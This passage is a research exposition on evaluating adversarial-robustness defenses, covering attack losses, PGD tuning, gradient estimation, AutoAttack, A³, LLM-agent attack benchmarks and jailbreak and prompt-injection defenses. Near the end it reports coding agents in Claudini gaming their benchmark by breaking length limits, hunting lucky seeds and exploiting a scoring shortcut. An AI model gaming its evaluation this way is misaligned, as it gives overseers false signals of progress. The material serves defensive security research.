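An attacker needs to fool only enough of an ensemble's networks to change its output. EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks, so fooling two is enough. On CIFAR-10, one network has full precision, and the other two use two-bit activations, one with four-bit weights and the other with two-bit weights. Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of the networks' average probabilities, which is an inconsistent loss for a majority vote.

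Suppose there are two classes and the three networks give probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.02 to the true class. The average is 0.37 and the loss is 0.99, but the true class wins by two votes to one. If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99, the loss is only 0.46, but the true class gets only one of the three votes.

The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at a budget of 0.1, more than three times as large, using 40 steps. The inconsistency probably did little harm because all three networks were easy to fool, so effort spent on the third cost nothing that mattered. For a sturdier ensemble, the attacker could fix a target class, compute its lead in each network, and maximize the middle one of the three leads:

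$$L_t(x') = \mathrm{median}\big(m_1(x'),\, m_2(x'),\, m_3(x')\big)$$

This is positive exactly when at least two networks vote for the target. Tramèr's group left it as an exercise to find out whether a consistent loss would bring accuracy to 0%.

Combining detectors makes an attack harder because the image has to get past all of them. *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018) examines three combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two were designed as ensembles, including feature squeezing. This defense classifies the original image, a copy with fewer color levels and a smoothed copy, and rejects the input if any two of the three predictions differ too much. Its designers intended the color reduction to remove small changes to many pixels and the smoothing to remove large changes to a few. The paper's attack evades feature squeezing with a differentiable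 loss that imitates both steps.

The third combination joined three detectors from unrelated papers, including the one by Gong and colleagues that the merged classifier had defeated. He attacked the ensemble and its components with the same optimizer and compared how much distortion was needed to fool each. This is a fairer test than the success rate alone, because if the detectors made up for one another's weaknesses, fooling all of them would take much more distortion than fooling the best one. He reports that an optimized attack evaded this combination too. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by He and others for the same lesson, that ensembles of weak defenses remain weak.

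Combining detectors also raises the false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs that are rejected. If three detectors each reject 5% of normal inputs, and their errors are independent, the combination rejects 14.3%. To bring the total back to 5%, the designers have to loosen each detector until it rejects only 1.7%, which makes each one easier to evade. An evaluator who compares the ensemble with its parts should therefore set the ensemble and each individual detector to the same false-positive rate.

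## Choosing and tuning the search, with or without gradients

Even when the loss measures success correctly, an attack can fail because its search stops too early, takes steps of the wrong size or follows gradients that don't lead to an adversarial example. The easiest remedy is to tune PGD. After that, the attacker can try a different kind of search or, if the gradients are useless, estimate better ones from the model's outputs.

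### Ensemble Diversity and the cost of ten short steps

Ensemble Diversity is a 2019 defense that trains several networks together. Its training objective rewards accuracy, uncertainty in the combined prediction, and disagreement between the networks about the less likely classes. The design doesn't block gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected standard attacks to work, but its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01.

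Two of the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model, and the paper's main text didn't mention this. The basic iterative method (BIM) also tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in that PGD starts from a random point inside the budget instead of the original image. Both ran for 10 steps of $\epsilon/10$.

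Those settings may explain BIM's lead. Ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ move a pixel by at most $\epsilon$. BIM starts in the middle of each pixel's allowed range, so it can just reach either edge. PGD may start anywhere in that $2\epsilon$-wide range. If the gradient always points upward, a pixel that starts at $-0.6\epsilon$ only reaches $0.4\epsilon$. Averaged over all starting points, pixels end at $0.75\epsilon$, so PGD leaves a quarter of the budget unused. Neither attack has extra steps to make up for changes in the gradient's direction.

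Tramèr's group started from the designers' own evaluation code and made these changes in turn:

| Change | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

The first change needed no extra computation and removed 22 of the 48 points. With steps of $0.3\epsilon$, PGD can cross a pixel's whole range in seven steps.

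Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, which showed that it had converged. But the images it hadn't fooled weren't robust, since a different search later fooled all of them.

### Step size, iterations and restarts

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps for at least a few inputs. Once the curve looks flat, the attacker doubles the number of steps to check that success doesn't rise. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps with a step size of 1, presumably one brightness level, but they cite a case that needed a million steps.

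PGD needs more steps when the budget is larger and fewer when each step is larger. At a minimum, the step size times the number of steps should be well above $2\epsilon$, so that a pixel can cross its allowed range and still reverse direction. If the steps are too large, PGD may keep jumping over the best value. Carlini's group suggests trying a smaller step if the loss gets worse as often as it gets better.

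Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the convergence check into a number. They frame the attack as minimizing a loss and track the lowest loss so far, because the raw loss can go up and down. They divide the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run. If the result is 1% or more, the attack hasn't converged. For example, if the lowest loss was 2.00 at the start, 0.53 after 40 steps and 0.50 after 50, the last ten steps contributed 0.03 of the total improvement of 1.50, or 2%, so the attack should run longer.

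The attacker should also keep the best image from the run. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. In *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, Foolbox's PGD fooled a network defended with k-Winners-Take-All on none of five images, while a version that kept the best image fooled it on two. Five images are too few to estimate how often returning the last image hides a successful attack.

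Random restarts help when different starting points lead to different perturbations. Carlini's group cites earlier work that found it effective to use at least ten starting points. Against Ensemble Diversity, one PGD run left 10% accuracy and three runs left 7%. Three runs would have left 0.1% if repeated runs on the same image failed independently, so PGD would probably fail on most of the remaining images from almost any starting point. More restarts might have succeeded on a few more images, but a different kind of search was a better use of the computation.

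To learn more from the path that PGD takes, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale images of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Against attacks with a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, but their average losses at the end of the attack differed by only 0.052. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably separate weak models from strong ones.

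The comparison is not a fair test of loss curves, because Durgule recorded the losses at a budget of 0.1. The two networks had similar robust accuracies at that budget, 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect similar losses.

The study's gradient measurements are more useful. Durgule calculated the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps. Early in the attack, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which was robust at both budgets. Gradients that change direction from step to step are therefore not enough evidence that a defense masks them. Durgule also recorded the step at which each image first fooled the network. This is easy to add to any attack, and if many images first fool the network in the last few steps, the run was probably too short.

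### Why a different search helps more than a similar one

The Ensemble Diversity paper tested many attacks, including BIM, PGD and MIM, which adds momentum. All three start at or near the original image and follow the same gradient, so if one fails on an image, the others will probably fail too. Running all three therefore adds little evidence beyond running one.

The Brendel-Bethge attack, described in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, however far it is from the original image $x$. In the paper's experiments, the starting image was the nearest one to $x$ that the model assigned to a different class. A binary search of up to ten steps along the line between the two images finds a point on the decision boundary. The attack then follows the boundary toward $x$.

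Let $a(x_k)$ be the true class's lead at the current point $x_k$, measured in log-probabilities, and let $b$ be the gradient of that lead, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The attack chooses its next step $\delta$ by solving

$$\min_{\delta} \|x - x_k - \delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top \delta = -a(x_k), \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r, \quad 0 \le x_k + \delta \le 1$$

The step should end as close to $x$ as possible. The first condition keeps the image on the boundary, where the lead is zero. The second limits the step's length, because the boundary is only approximately flat, and the third keeps the pixels valid. (The paper prints the first condition without the minus sign, which would double the lead instead of removing it.)

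For example, an image might have two pixels, both 0, and a straight boundary where the pixels add up to 0.8. The attack has reached the boundary at (0.8, 0), which is 0.80 from the original. The nearest boundary point is (0.4, 0.4). The attack gets there in three steps no longer than 0.2, and the distance falls to 0.67, then 0.59, then 0.57. On a real network the boundary curves, so the attack recalculates $b$ at every step.

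This search has two advantages when PGD stalls. It starts in a different part of the input space, and it stays where two classes are nearly tied, so a confident prediction is less likely to make the gradient vanish. Brendel and colleagues compared it with PGD on six models, five of which appear here. They set each model's $L_\infty$ budget so that the best attack would leave about 50% accuracy.

| Model | PGD | Brendel-Bethge |
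| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 60.1% | 49.1% |
| Provable defense, MNIST | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Logit pairing, small ImageNet images | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| No defense, ImageNet | 51.0% | 37.0% |

The Brendel-Bethge attack's designers ran these tests themselves, but they tuned the competing attacks over a large range of settings and repeated every attack five times. Their attack gained almost nothing on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where well-tuned PGD already worked well. In a targeted test on logit pairing, PGD with the Adam optimizer reduced accuracy to 0.6%, slightly lower than the 0.9% left by the Brendel-Bethge attack. The Brendel-Bethge attack is therefore best used as a second search alongside PGD.

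Against Ensemble Diversity, Tramèr's group started the new attack from points that 20 steps of PGD had found at a perturbation budget of 0.15, fifteen times the real budget. Twenty steps of the new attack then fooled the ensemble on about two in seven of the images where PGD had failed, and repeating the attack fooled it on the rest.

### A loss surface full of jumps

PGD and the Brendel-Bethge attack both need gradients that describe the loss beyond the immediate neighborhood of the current image. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2020) proposes a defense deliberately designed to make gradients uninformative beyond that range. In the version that Tramèr's group attacked, each layer keeps only the largest tenth of its values, so the loss jumps after tiny changes to the image.

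The loss is nearly flat between jumps, and the gradient gives the slope there but no information about the jumps. When Tramèr's group ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, the loss fluctuated without improving reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

The original results contained a hint of this. Two of the attacks, C&W and DeepFool, minimize the $L_2$ size of the perturbation, so they should do much worse than PGD under an $L_\infty$ limit. They were often within a few points of PGD, which suggests PGD was working badly.

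### Estimating a gradient from outputs

An attacker can smooth out the jumps by replacing the loss with its average over Gaussian noise around the image:

$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[L(x + \sigma u)\big] = \int L(v)\, p_\sigma(v - x)\, dv$$

Here $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, $v = x + \sigma u$ is the noisy image, and $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. In the integral, $x$ appears only in the density, so the attacker can differentiate that and leave $L$ alone. The gradient of $p_\sigma(v-x)$ with respect to $x$ is $p_\sigma(v-x)\,(v-x)/\sigma^2$, which gives

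$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[L(x+\sigma u)\, u\big]$$

Since $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, averaging this formula over both gives the paired version:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{L(x+\sigma u) - L(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\, u\right]$$

The attacker draws $n$ random directions, evaluates the loss on both sides of the image along each one, and averages the results. Pairing the evaluations cancels the part the two losses share, which would otherwise add noise to the estimate.

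Suppose the loss is a pixel value rounded to the nearest 0.1, with the pixel at 0.52 and $\sigma = 0.1$. The true gradient at that point is zero, although the loss rises with an average slope of 1 as the pixel value increases.

| $u$ | Loss at $0.52 + 0.1u$ | Loss at $0.52 - 0.1u$ | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
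| 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.25 |

The mean is 1.04, close to the average slope. As with ordinary finite differences, the points must be far enough apart. With $\sigma = 0.01$ they would be too close together, and the estimate would be zero.

Each random direction gives information about only one combination of an image's many values. If the loss is linear near the image, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of directions and $d$ is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.13 with 50 directions, 0.50 with 1,000 and 0.87 with 10,000. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it is only 0.25 with 10,000 directions.

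### Breaking k-Winners-Take-All

Tramèr's group took 100 steps, each using 20,000 copies of the image with added noise of standard deviation 8/255, for a total of about two million copies per image. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0% and the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.16%.

The paper's description of the attack contradicts its formula, which is a problem for anyone trying to reproduce it. The text describes a black-box attack that queries the model and estimates gradients from finite differences, but the printed formula averages the network's own gradients at the noisy points. These methods give very different results on a staircase. All eight points in the example are on flat steps, so their average gradient is zero, and using more points wouldn't help. The plateaus of k-Winners-Take-All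 aren't perfectly flat, so averaging gradients might still give some direction, but it would miss the jumps.

The formula also divides by $\sigma$, which belongs in a finite difference but serves no purpose in an average of gradients. SecML-Torch describes its adaptation of the attack as using finite differences, without white-box gradients. With 300 samples per step, that version fooled the network on four of the five test images. The paper's formula is probably a misprint, but the released code is a better guide than either description.

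### Score-based attacks

A score-based attack uses only the model's output scores. The simplest kind estimates the gradient as above, takes a PGD step, returns to the perturbation budget and repeats. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini's group recommend three:

- ZOO estimates gradients numerically and then runs gradient descent. It is powerful, but it can fail when the loss surface is hard to optimize over.
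- NES needs relatively few queries, at the price of larger perturbations. One variant works when the attacker sees only the scores of the top few classes, or only the label.
- SPSA can cope with difficult loss surfaces and has broken many defenses, but it has many settings that can be hard to tune.

The guidelines warn that black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more queries than white-box ones, and that needing more than 100,000 queries is not unusual. All three attacks also need scores that change when the image does. If a defense rounds its probabilities to 0 and 1, the paired differences are zero almost everywhere. A white-box attacker can get around this by reading the logits before the rounding.

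### Decision-based attacks

A decision-based attack sees only the final label, which changes nowhere except at a decision boundary. It therefore has to find the boundary and stay close to it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which works roughly as follows:

1. Start from an image that the model already misclassifies.
2. Propose a small random move that brings the image closer to the original.
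3. Query the model, and keep the move only if the label is still wrong.
4. Repeat until the image stops getting closer.

The Brendel-Bethge attack follows the same route but calculates each move from a gradient instead of guessing. The Boundary Attack needs many more queries because it guesses, but a defense has fewer ways to stop it by accident. The 2017 paper reports that the Boundary Attack broke defensive distillation and was competitive with the best gradient-based attacks. Carlini's group agrees that its perturbations are often about as small as those from gradient-based attacks. Tramèr's group adds that the attack has to run until it converges, so a short run is weak evidence about the defense.

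This kind of search is also convenient against detectors, because the attacker can replace "the label is wrong" in the third step with "the label is wrong and the detector accepts the image" without combining any losses. A normal image from another class usually meets both conditions and can serve as the starting point. Starting points are harder to find when the goal is stricter. *GSBAK* (2025) presents a score-based attack that tries to put several chosen labels at the top of the model's ranking, and it reports that finding a first image that does this is a serious difficulty.

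### Why random defenses defeat these searches

When a defense is randomized, a single label can be misleading. The Boundary Attack may keep a move because the defense misclassified the image once by chance, then continue from that image as if it were adversarial.

Repeating queries reduces the problem, but the attacker needs many of them. Near the boundary, the attacker may need to distinguish an image that fools the defense on 55% of draws from one that fools it on 50%. With 400 queries per image, the standard error of each rate is still about 2.5 points, half the difference between them.

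Score-based attacks have a similar weakness. Random changes in the scores enter each paired difference, and dividing by $2\sigma$ magnifies them when $\sigma$ is small. An evaluator who controls the random seed can avoid much of this noise by using the same draw for both sides of a pair and a new draw for the next pair. An attacker without that control needs more directions or more queries at each point.

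Surviving a score-based or decision-based attack is therefore weak evidence that a randomized defense is robust. If the defense's gradients are usable, an attack that averages them over random draws (EOT) is a better test.

### Transfer attacks as a substitute

The k-Winners-Take-All paper included one black-box test, which used adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network to attack the original. The paper called this the strongest black-box attack and used no score-based or decision-based attacks.

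Tramèr's group disagrees, because two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations when trained from different random weights. Fooling both therefore often takes a much larger perturbation. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attack with a 50% success rate leaves 50% accuracy, so it can't disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%, such as 13.1%.

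When the attacker can't build a nearly identical copy of the target model, Carlini's group suggests attacking a source model that is as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data, or a strong adversarially trained network. It also helps to attack several source models at once and to continue until they assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

Transfer attacks take little compute and don't use the defense's gradients, so they are a good test for gradient masking even when they are too weak to measure robustness.

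### Choosing a search

A white-box attacker can always compute labels, scores and, in some form, gradients. The choice of search method depends on which of these contain useful information and how much compute each evaluation takes.

Pintor's group offers a quick test of the loss surface. The attacker evaluates the loss at 100 random points within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 from the image. If the loss at these points differs from its original value by 10% or more on average, gradients at single points are unlikely to help. For example, if the original loss is 0.50, an average change of 0.08 is 16% and fails the test. The attacker can repeat the test with the defense's random draws fixed to find out whether its randomness is the cause.

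| What the attacker finds | Search to try first |
| --- | --- |
| The loss improves steadily under PGD | PGD with more steps and restarts, then Brendel-Bethge |
| The loss jumps even with fixed draws | Paired differences with wide noise |
| The loss jumps only when the draws change | PGD with gradients averaged over draws |
| Only the final label is informative | Boundary Attack, run until it converges |
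| Each evaluation takes a second or more | PGD with a stand-in gradient (BPDA), or transfer from a nearly identical model |

The time each query takes can rule out an otherwise suitable search. The slower version of ME-Net takes about a second per image, so the two million evaluations used against k-Winners-Take-All would take 23 days for each image. The BPDA attack that worked on ME-Net, with 200 steps and 40 random masks per step, needs 8,000 evaluations, which take a little over two hours.

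Random sampling is a useful check on any of these searches. Carlini's group suggests trying a few hundred thousand random points for each of about a hundred images, starting far from the original and moving closer after every success. The attacker should then compare the results image by image. If random sampling or another gradient-free search succeeds where PGD failed, those images are the best place to look for the fault in the gradient attack.

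## How far the work can be automated

A program can do most of the repetitive work of trying out step sizes, losses and random restarts. But Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool could evaluate every defense comprehensively. Their main evidence was AutoAttack, which they considered the state of the art in automated attacks. Its designers had tested it on four of the study's thirteen defenses, and on two of those it succeeded only partially, while the handmade attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many of the other defenses, such as those with detectors.

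AutoAttack's failures and the informal no-free-lunch argument are weak evidence for a claim about every possible tool. AutoAttack runs the same few attacks on every defense, so its failures mostly show the limits of a fixed set. The no-free-lunch argument is also about fixed attacks, but a program could adapt its attack to the defense. Such a program would still miss some weaknesses, as people do.

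### What AutoAttack combines

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test with no settings to choose, because even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines had published poor evaluations. Two of its four attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The first step is $2\epsilon$, enough to carry a pixel across its whole allowed range. In a 100-step run, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each reduction, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

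One APGD attack maximizes cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), whose untargeted form is

$$\frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. This is the margin loss divided by a measure of how spread out the logits are. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.5. With logits of 200, 100 and 0 it is still −0.5, so a defense can't hide its gradients just by making its logits larger.

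The table shows the accuracy of two defenses from earlier sections under each attack, at budgets of about 8/255. MMC, the defense that picks the nearest class center, had 93.5% clean accuracy, and an adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All had 79.3%.

| Attack | How it searches | MMC | k-Winners-Take-All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD with cross-entropy | One untargeted run | 89.5% | 40.0% |
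| APGD with DLR | One run for each of nine wrong classes | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest successful perturbation, for nine wrong classes | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries, using only the scores | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| AutoAttack | All four attacks combined | 0.0% | 18.5% |

On MMC, almost all of the improvement came from changing the loss, and AutoAttack did as well as the loss that Tramèr's group wrote for this defense. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB had no effect and the only gradient-free attack did best. The handmade attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, so AutoAttack's result here is probably one of the two partial successes.

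AutoAttack can also beat a handmade attack. Croce and Hein's version for randomized defenses averages 20 gradients per step. It left 26.3% accuracy on adversarially trained ME-Net, compared with 32% for the handmade attack by Tramèr's group, although the trained models and test images may have differed. Without adversarial training, the handmade attack was stronger, leaving 15% accuracy compared with 18.2% for AutoAttack.

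Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that had no random components and measured lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not the ultimate attack, so they disagree with Tramèr's group less than the strongly worded 2020 conclusion suggests.

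### Searching over attack components

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated some of the adaptation itself. They noticed that handmade attacks reuse a limited number of parts, and wrote a program, A³, that searches over combinations of them. It has three kinds of choice to make:

- **The model to attack.** A³ can remove a layer, or use BPDA with the identity or a small trained network as the stand-in.
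- **The loss.** The options include targeted and untargeted losses, logits or probabilities, and matching the logits of a normal image.
- **The search.** A³ chooses among eight algorithms, including PGD, C&W and the gradient estimator NES, and sets their parameters, restarts and averaging over random draws.

A³ first runs a standard attack with each possible change to the model and keeps the change that works best. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best 16, tests those on 200 images, keeps four, and tests those on 400 to pick one. This takes 11,200 runs on single images, while trying all 64 attacks on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would take 640,000. A³ repeats the process on the images where the chosen attack failed, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

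Yao and colleagues tested A³ on 24 defenses. On ten of them, it lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, even though the researchers had added BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fairer. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong, but A³'s attacks typically ran about twice as fast.

The two largest gains depended on extra computation. The 50.8-point gain came from a sequence of eight attacks, while the usual sequence of three gained 38.1 points. On one version of k-Winners-Take-All, A³ gained only 1.4 points until Yao's group allowed much more time per image, which raised the gain to 47.2. The resulting attack took 38 hours to run, while AutoAttack took less than three.

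On five leading adversarially trained models, the results of A³ and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.08 points, and A³ was slightly worse on one. These models have usable gradients, so there was little for a tailored attack to fix.

Yao's group also compared A³ with three handmade attacks that they had left out of its search space. For k-Winners-Take-All, they made the test harder by removing NES, the kind of search that had broken the defense. A³ still cut accuracy to 2.3%, compared with 0.16% for the handmade attack. On the detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, A³ cut accuracy to 3.1%, compared with 0% for the binary search between two images. It had found a weak form of PGD whose adversarial examples weren't confident enough to trigger the detector. The third defense also rejects suspicious inputs, and its designers had cut its accuracy to 31.6% by combining their own adaptive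 attack with black-box attacks. A³ cut it to 39.5% with three attacks and 26.9% with eight.

These results contradict the strongest reading of the 2020 claim, since the program found good attacks on unusual defenses without anyone tailoring them. But people had supplied a working version of each defense and a list of parts for building attacks, many taken from earlier successful attacks. Yao's group accept that the list will always be incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack.

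*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates a smaller part of the problem. It builds sets of attacks from those already in AutoAttack, so it is less likely to help when attacking a defense requires a new loss or a stand-in gradient.

### AutoAdvExBench

With AutoAttack and A³, a person still has to read the defense's paper and get its code to run. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on large language models could do this work. An agent here is a program that lets the model write code, run it, read the output and try again.

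Their benchmark, released in March 2025, contains 51 implementations of real defenses. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that described clearly different defenses and had public code. Most of the code didn't run even after a few hours of manual work, which left 46 papers. The benchmark also includes 24 teaching versions from a self-study course, which rewrites published defenses to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible.

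For each defense, the agent has to alter 1,000 images within a fixed budget. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the original images. When the researchers simply gave a model the paper and the code and asked for an attack, no model succeeded, even in eight attempts. When the models could debug their code, the best one broke three defenses. The researchers got further by splitting the task into four stages, in roughly the order a human attacker would follow. These are the numbers of real defenses on which two models completed each stage.

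| Stage | What the agent has to produce | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward pass | A function that takes an image and returns class probabilities | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable version | The same function with usable gradients | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | One gradient step that works as an attack | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack | A multi-step attack such as PGD that halves accuracy | 6 | 11 |

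Success on the teaching versions of defenses, which have clean, simplified code, did not predict success on real code well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defenses, the most of any model, and 13 of the 24 teaching versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the teaching versions but only six real defenses (one caption in the paper gives nine).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 real defenses, and on 29 of them it never produced a differentiable version. Many defenses change the image in ordinary Python code that is hard to rewrite as operations a gradient can pass through. With some randomized defenses, Claude had a correct forward pass but didn't recognize it because the outputs never matched exactly. Most failures at later stages involved useless gradients. In one case, Claude wrapped a non-differentiable step in a custom gradient that returned the sum of the image's pixels. When a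 defense masked its gradients, Claude never found the right fix.

Old software was another obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would be 11 of 35.

Even a perfect attacker probably couldn't score 51, because the benchmark includes TRADES, a form of adversarial training. In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack left a TRADES model with 53.1% accuracy, more than half of its 84.9% clean accuracy. On the other hand, the models might have seen published breaks of some of the defenses in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving a model the earlier attack paper didn't significantly raise its success rate.

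Several defenses appear in more than one of these studies, and the table compares how much accuracy each approach left them. The implementations, base models and budgets aren't always the same, so small differences mean little.

| Defense | By hand | AutoAttack | A³ | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 0% to 0.16% | 5.4% to 18.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 0% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 36.4% |
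| MMC | Below 0.5% | 0.0% | Not tested | No working attack |
| SABRE, original version | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 3.1% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 11.3% | 61.8% | Not tested | 83.7% |

The agents' failure on MMC looks like a programming problem, because unmodified AutoAttack breaks the defense once someone gets the defense running. Attacking "Ensemble everything everywhere" is harder to automate, because its attackers first had to discover that CrossMax was masking the gradients.

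The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025. Language models have since become much better at programming, so the test scores can't show how well current models would do on the benchmark.

### Attacks on language models

Researchers have since applied adaptive evaluation to defenses for language models. These defenses try to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve such defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, often because their designers had tested them on a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr's group used existing general techniques and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

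People did much of the adapting. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand for any that merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario. They note that skilled people still routinely outperform automated attacks on language models, whereas a simple program finds adversarial images far better than any person can. Automated attacks do worse on language models partly because text can't be changed in small continuous steps, which makes gradients unreliable.

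*Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that design attack algorithms for language models. The agents started with more than 30 published algorithms and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. They wrote, tested and revised new versions for about a hundred rounds. Their best algorithm succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The success rate against a safety filter rose from less than 50% to as much as 80%.

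Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. Results depended heavily on the starting library. One agent reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library but only 2.12 when it started from a single method. A³ similarly depends on its list of parts, but the agents could rewrite theirs.

The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions, one began to exceed the length limit for the attack text and search for lucky random seeds. These tricks improved its score on the training task but didn't help on new ones. Another found a shortcut that satisfied the benchmark without producing a better attack, and the researchers told it to stop. They argue that attacks designed by agents should now be the minimum test for any new defense. But *Claudini* is mainly evidence about designing a search, because its agents started with a clear loss and usable gradients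 and didn't have to work out from someone else's code why an attack was failing.

### Which steps still need judgment

The search is the easiest step to automate. APGD sets the step size automatically, and A³ can select an algorithm better than most people would by trial and error. A³ can also select a loss if a suitable one is on its list, but a defense with a new decision rule may need a loss that nobody has written yet.

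Most of the agents' failures in 2025 came from getting the defense to run and making it differentiable. Much of that work is ordinary programming, so better models should help directly. It is less clear how much they would help when the code runs, the gradients aren't zero and the attack still fails. The attacker then has to hypothesize a cause and design an experiment to test it. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* did this badly, although a current model might do better.

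People also have to define success, and automation makes mistakes in that definition more dangerous. A program that tries thousands of attacks and scores them with a faulty script will tend to select the ones that exploit the fault. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit the code that checks its final images.

An automated attack that succeeds is as good as a handmade one, since anyone can check the adversarial examples. When an automated attack fails, the result is harder to interpret. Tramèr's group could explain why they trusted the accuracy that remained after their attack on asymmetrical adversarial training. AutoAttack and A³ only return a number, so someone still has to work out whether the defense is robust or the tool lacked the right attack. Automated tools are therefore most useful for rejecting weak defenses early. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense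 in 2025, which is very little compared with the cost of an expert's time for the same attack.
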